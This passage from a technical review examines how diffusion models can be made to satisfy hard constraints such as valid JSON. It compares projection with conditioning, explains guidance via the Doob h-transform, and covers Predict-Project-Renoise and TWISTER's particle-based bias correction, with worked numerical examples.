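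Thimmaiah and colleagues identify a related problem in masked models. The total computed with an automaton is the probability of valid text under a denoiser frozen at the current state. This total can change after the next step, when the network makes a new prediction. Diffinity also computes $Z$ with the denoiser frozen at the current state.

With the true probability and small enough steps, guidance at $\gamma = 1$ would produce only valid text. It produced valid JSON 30.4% of the time, which suggests that the approximation matters. The 256 steps may have been too coarse, or $Z$ may have been too inaccurate, and the experiments don't separate the two. A larger $\gamma$ makes more outputs satisfy the constraint, but the guidance then no longer follows Bayes' rule.

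### Adding an exact projection at the end

Guidance and projection can be combined. Using the Viterbi search suggested earlier for the last step should make all of Diffinity's outputs valid, as long as the last prediction gives at least one permitted 64-token string a nonzero probability. This is an inference from how the search works, not a published result.

The search would leave every valid output unchanged. Picking the most probable token at each position gives the most probable string, so if that string is permitted, the search returns it. The search could therefore reduce quality only in the outputs that now fail, which are 3% to 15% for most of the word rules and 32% for JSON.

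How much repair would degrade those outputs is unknown. If a JSON object lacks only its closing brace, changing one or two tokens may be enough. But for the schemas where all ten attempts failed, the text may contain nothing close to a valid object. The search would then have to replace the text with one, using tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

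## Does enforcing a constraint preserve the model's distribution?

A sampler can satisfy a constraint every time and still produce outputs in the wrong proportions. For example, a model might sample from a standard normal distribution under a constraint that permits only numbers of at least 1. Projection moves every smaller number to 1, whereas conditioning discards the smaller numbers and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

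| | Projection | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs exactly equal to 1 | 84% | 0% |
| Outputs above 2 | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Mean | 1.08 | 1.53 |

Every output is valid in both columns, but only conditioning keeps the relative probabilities of the valid numbers. The same thing happens with tokens. Suppose three tokens have embeddings 0, 1 and 3 and probabilities 20%, 60% and 20%, and the rule bans the middle one. Projection moves the middle token's 60% to the first token, which is nearer, so the first token appears 80% of the time. Conditioning gives the two permitted tokens 50% each.

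These examples project only once, at the end. Projecting earlier lets the model adjust, but the adjustment can be wrong. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (Aghapour, Bayraktar and Cohen, 2026) studies constraints that fix part of a sample, such as completing a picture when half of its pixels are known. Pasting required tokens into a continuous text model is one such constraint. The score of the fixed part has a simple formula because it points toward the known values. For the free part, projection-based samplers use the model's ordinary score, which depends only on a noisy version of the fixed part.

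Suppose a model has learned only "ab" and "ba", equally often, and the user requires "b" at the first position. The second token must then be "a". But early in sampling, when the first position is almost pure noise, the network still gives "a" and "b" about equal probability at the second position. Aghapour and colleagues prove that the resulting error is small when little dependence remains between the fixed and free parts at the current noise level. Their method therefore starts at an intermediate noise level, uses Langevin steps to sample a free part that fits the fixed part, and then denoises. It produced better images than a strong projection-based method, with the largest gains when the known pixels determined the least about the rest of the image.

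### The score that gives the right distribution

Let $h_t(z)$ be the probability that the finished sample will obey the rule, given the noisy state $z$. If $C$ is the feasible set, Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy states among the runs that end in $C$:

$$p_t(z \mid C) = \frac{p_t(z)\,h_t(z)}{P(C)}.$$

The denominator doesn't depend on $z$, so taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the ordinary score plus $\nabla_z \log h_t(z)$. This is the formula behind Diffinity's update, but with the true probability in place of the acceptance probability. With exact values and small enough steps, a sampler that follows this constrained score produces the conditioned distribution.

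In the number example, take a noise level with $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$. A state at 0 has only a 4.8% chance of ending at 1 or above, and the extra term pushes it upwards with a strength of 2.8. A state at 2 has an 84% chance, and the push is only 0.38. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, write the push in a form that makes the contrast with projection clear:

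$$\nabla_z \log h_t(z) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z,\, x \in C] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\Big).$$

The first average is over valid outcomes only, and the second is the ordinary clean estimate. For the state at 0, the average over valid outcomes is 1.25 and the ordinary estimate is 0. Projecting the ordinary estimate would give 1, the edge of the feasible set, because projection doesn't depend on how probability is spread beyond the edge.

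In theory, guidance can guarantee a valid result because the push grows without bound as the noise disappears. At $\sigma_t = 0.05$, a state at 0 gets a push of about 400, but no finite push is enough for a guarantee. A real sampler therefore lacks one, since it stops after finitely many steps and has only an estimate of $h_t$.

### The Doob h-transform

The same correction exists for samplers that move between discrete states, such as partly masked texts. It multiplies the probability of each step by

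$$\frac{h(\text{next state})}{h(\text{current state})}.$$

Suppose a sampler can move to state A or state B with equal probability. From A it finishes with a valid text 90% of the time, and from B 30% of the time. The current state therefore has a 60% chance of a valid ending. The correction raises the probability of A to $0.5 \times 0.9/0.6 = 75\%$ and lowers that of B to 25%.

Over a complete run, the intermediate values of $h$ cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the final value, which is 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one, divided by the starting value. Every valid run therefore becomes more probable by the same factor, and every invalid run becomes impossible.

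This is the Doob h-transform, which Joseph Doob published in 1957. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (2023) used it to describe how a diffusion model can meet a hard constraint. Computing $h$ is difficult because $h$ depends on everything the network will predict in later steps.

One way to estimate $h$ is to learn it from labelled examples. Jaiswal and Farooque add noise to the examples and train a small network to predict whether the clean version passed a yes-or-no check. The check doesn't have to be differentiable, so it could be a parser. On handwritten digits, the variance of the estimated $h$ fell by a factor of 492 between light and heavy noise. At heavy noise almost every state has the same chance of success, so even a perfect estimate gives the sampler little guidance.

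The size of the push matters as well as its direction. Some guidance methods rescale the gradient so that every sample gets a push of the same size, and they would push the states at 0 and 2 above equally hard. When Jaiswal and Farooque rescaled the gradient this way on small photographs, keeping the average push unchanged, the share of valid images fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points.

Learned guidance doesn't guarantee that samples satisfy the constraint. It raised the share of small molecules that passed a property filter from 54.3% to 96.8%, and the share of Stable Diffusion images that passed a different check from 7.2% to 60.0%. These experiments used stronger guidance than the exact formula specifies, so even a perfect estimate would not have produced the conditioned distribution.

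The data used to estimate $h$ also affect which distribution is preserved. An estimate from real data reflects the distribution of that data, while preserving the model's own distribution requires an estimate from the model's own runs. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, take the second approach. They note that an accurate estimate of $h$ can have an inaccurate gradient, so one of their two methods learns the gradient directly.

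### Predict-Project-Renoise

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe start from a correction that would produce the right distribution without computing $h$. At a fixed noise level, it repeats two steps:

1. Draw a valid clean sample from the distribution of clean samples given the current noisy state.
2. Add noise to that sample to return to the same noise level.

If the noisy state already has the correct distribution, the first step produces a clean sample from the conditioned distribution, and the second adds noise to it, giving a noisy state that again has the correct distribution. This is the only distribution the two steps leave unchanged, because Gaussian noise can move a state anywhere. Repeating the steps therefore brings any starting distribution to the correct one.

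The random draw in the first step is usually intractable, so Predict-Project-Renoise replaces it with a single point. It adjusts the noisy state until the denoiser's output satisfies the constraint, then uses that output as the clean sample. At each noise level, the sampler takes one ordinary denoising step and then repeats the projection and renoising $M$ times.

The replacement introduces a bias. Let $\ell$ be the largest factor by which projecting and denoising can stretch the distance between two states, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference that the replacement makes in one round. If $\alpha_t\ell < 1$, the error after $M$ rounds is at most

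$$(\alpha_t \ell)^M D_0 + \frac{\Delta}{1-\alpha_t \ell},$$

where $D_0$ is the distance at the start from the approximate method's own long-run distribution, and all distances are Wasserstein distances. With $\alpha_t\ell = 0.5$, five rounds shrink the first term by a factor of 32. The second term stays at $2\Delta$ however many rounds the sampler runs. It is small when the noisy state leaves only one plausible valid sample.

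### What the experiments show about fidelity

The clearest test used points in a plane, where Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe could approximate the correct distribution with reference points from rejection sampling. They combined two distributions with 12 random constraints. To compare the results, they pooled the generated and reference points, linked each point to its nearest neighbours, and measured the share of links that joined a generated point to a reference point. This share should be 0.5 if the distributions match.

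Predict-Project-Renoise met the constraint within a small tolerance 79.0% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the next most reliable method. Their link shares were almost the same, at 0.375 and 0.373, and another method also reached 0.375. On this test, the advantage of Predict-Project-Renoise was in meeting the constraint, not in matching the constrained distribution, although the paper describes its method as the closest to that distribution. Projected Diffusion Models had a link share of 0.002, so its points were almost never neighbours of correct ones.

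The second test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves. The sampler received the sine of the wave's height at three moments and had to generate the whole history. Predict-Project-Renoise produced valid histories 82.7% of the time, while no other method exceeded 1.0%. Its typical error was 0.503, compared with 0.614 for the next best method. But Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe expected the samples to agree closely with the one true history behind each observation, so a method that replaces a random draw with a single point loses little on this test.

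They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- Without renoising, the sampler diverged on the wave equation and failed badly on the points in a plane.
- Projecting the clean estimate directly, instead of through the denoiser, produced no valid wave histories.
- More rounds of projection and renoising kept improving the waves, but the benefit soon levelled off for the points in a plane.

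In the weather test, the sampler had to generate 24 hours of global weather that matched a known state at noon. Each hour contained about 100 million numbers. The average of 32 samples had a temperature error of 1.40 degrees, compared with 1.54 for the next best, a guidance method called MMPS.

The samples were also too similar to each other. In a well-calibrated forecast, the spread of the samples matches the error of their average, so the ratio of spread to error is 1. For temperature, Predict-Project-Renoise had a ratio of 0.59, compared with 0.75 for MMPS, and its ratio was also lower for the other four weather variables. We would expect this kind of bias from using a single point in place of a random draw, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

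### What a version for text would need

Predict-Project-Renoise needs a differentiable measure of how badly a sample breaks the rule. According to the paper, the method can't be applied directly to discrete constraints. A search for the nearest permitted text could replace the gradient steps, but the single point would then cause a larger problem, because it would have to be one specific text.

Suppose a rule permits two texts, represented by +1 and −1, and the correct probabilities are 70% and 30%. In each round, the sampler computes the clean estimate, moves it to the nearer text and adds noise. With $\alpha_t = 0.6$, a state that came from +1 switches to −1 9% of the time, while a state that came from −1 switches to +1 43% of the time. Over many rounds, the share of +1 converges to 82% instead of 70%, so running more rounds doesn't correct the error. With more noise, at $\alpha_t = 0.3$,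 it converges to 95%.

The error bound doesn't help either. Two states on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close and still go to different texts, so no finite $\ell$ exists.

Drawing the text at random would restore the 70% and 30%. For longer texts, the sampler could use the automaton sums to draw a permitted string from the conditioned per-position prediction. This only approximates the ideal first step, because the prediction treats the tokens as independent. When the noise is heavy, the sampler could therefore draw permitted strings that the model would never generate.

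*Split Gibbs Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) describes an approach that may avoid this problem. It keeps two versions of the sample, $x$ and $y$, and alternates between them. One step draws a $y$ that suits the constraint and is close to $x$. The other draws an $x$ that suits the model and is close to $y$. Neither step needs the constraint's gradient. Earlier versions for continuous diffusion penalise the distance between the two by

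$$\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\eta^2},$$

which makes the second step an ordinary denoising problem with $y$ as the noisy input.

For continuous text diffusion, $y$ could be the embeddings of a permitted string. The squared distance is a sum over positions, so the sampler could use the automaton to draw $y$ exactly, without assuming that the model's tokens are independent. As $\eta$ shrinks, $x$ and $y$ have to agree, and their shared distribution approaches the model's distribution conditioned on the rule. But a small $\eta$ also makes it hard to move from one text to another, so the sampler would have to start with a large $\eta$ and reduce it gradually. Each draw of $x$ would also take many network evaluations. This combination is inferred from how the two methods work and would need testing on a real model.

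### Why exact steps can add up to a biased text

In masked diffusion, an automaton can condition each prediction exactly on the constraint, so the sampler doesn't need a single-point approximation. Dang and Ermon describe sampling from the model's full distribution under a constraint as intractable, so they condition each step instead. Thimmaiah and colleagues show where conditioning each step differs from sampling the full distribution under the constraint.

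Each step keeps only some of the tokens it draws. The automaton weights them by the probability of a valid completion under the network's current predictions, but that probability changes once the network processes the new tokens. The sampler has already kept these tokens by then and never revises them.

The paper's example has three tokens, each "a" or "b". The rule permits any number of a's followed by at least one b. The third token is already "b", and the sampler fills the second position, then the first. Initially, the network gives the two letters equal probability at each unfilled position.

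If the second token is "a", the only valid string is "aab", which starts with "a". The current prediction gives that first token a probability of 0.5. If the second token is "b", both "abb" and "bbb" are valid, so the probability is 1. The sampler therefore chooses "a" as the second token with probability $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$.

Now suppose that once "a" is in place, the network raises the probability of another "a" at the first position to 0.9. The sampler should have used 0.9 instead of 0.5, which would have given "a" a probability of $0.9/(0.9+1) = 9/19$. The text "aab" therefore appears 33% of the time instead of 47%, even though each step was exact given the network's predictions at the time.

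Let $Z(x'; x)$ be the probability of completing the partial text $x'$ validly when the network's predictions come from the partial text $x$. The bias depends on how much this value changes when the network reads the new text:

$$\frac{Z(x_t; x_t)}{Z(x_t; x_{t-1})}.$$

In the example, this ratio is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ after "a" and 1 after "b". Thimmaiah and colleagues prove that the sampler is unbiased exactly when the product of these ratios is the same for every valid run. The products are always the same if the rule permits everything or if the sampler fills all the positions in one step, but they can differ otherwise.

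### The TWISTER correction

TWISTER, the method in the same paper, corrects the bias with sequential Monte Carlo, which runs several copies of the sampler and weights them against each other. The copies are called particles. At each step:

1. Every particle takes one exact constrained step.
2. The network reads each new partial text and makes new predictions.
3. The sampler multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio above.
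4. If the weights become too uneven, the sampler copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones.

Sampling already produces most of the automaton sums needed for the ratios. In the example, a particle with "a" gets a weight of 1.8 and one with "b" gets a weight of 1. The weighted chances are then $1/3 \times 1.8 = 0.6$ and $2/3$, which have the correct ratio of 9 to 10.

The correction is exact only with infinitely many particles. If the sampler outputs one particle, chosen in proportion to the weights, the example gives these results:

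| Particles | Probability of "aab" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 39.7% |
| 4 | 43.4% |
| 8 | 45.4% |
| Correct value | 47.4% |

A single particle gets no correction, since its weight has nothing to compete with.

To measure the bias on real models, Thimmaiah and colleagues grouped common tokens into a few classes and wrote simple regular expressions over those classes. Unconstrained sampling satisfied these rules often enough for rejection sampling to supply the correct distribution. They then measured the distance between that distribution and those produced by Dang and Ermon's method and by TWISTER with four and eight particles, for 1 to 16 denoising steps. The paper reports these distances only in a graph, so the practical gain is harder to judge than the theorem. The rules were also much simpler than a JSON schema.

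The correction's effect on speed is clearer. On 94 JSON tasks, Dream-7B's base version took an average of 22 seconds per output with Dang and Ermon's uncorrected method and 42 seconds with the four-particle correction. The ratio was similar for the other five models. Running the correction with one particle took 32 seconds, even though this gives the same distribution as the uncorrected method. Thimmaiah and colleagues say they didn't optimise their code for speed.

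Validity hardly changed. With either method, every output was valid JSON, and 98% or 99% matched the schema. We would expect this, since the correction changes only how often each valid text appears. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct more often, so we don't know whether users would notice the difference.

A similar correction should work for guided continuous diffusion. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* presents Diffinity as sampling from the base model conditioned on valid syntax, but the acceptance probability that guides it is only approximate. Both the guided step and Plaid's ordinary step are Gaussian with known means, so a sampler could compute how much the guidance changed the probability of each move. It could run several guided particles, weight them by this change and by their acceptance probabilities, and give a final weight of zero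 to any text that breaks the rule. With enough particles, errors in the acceptance probability would make sampling less efficient but would not distort the output distribution. But if every particle broke the rule, the sampler would have nothing valid to output.
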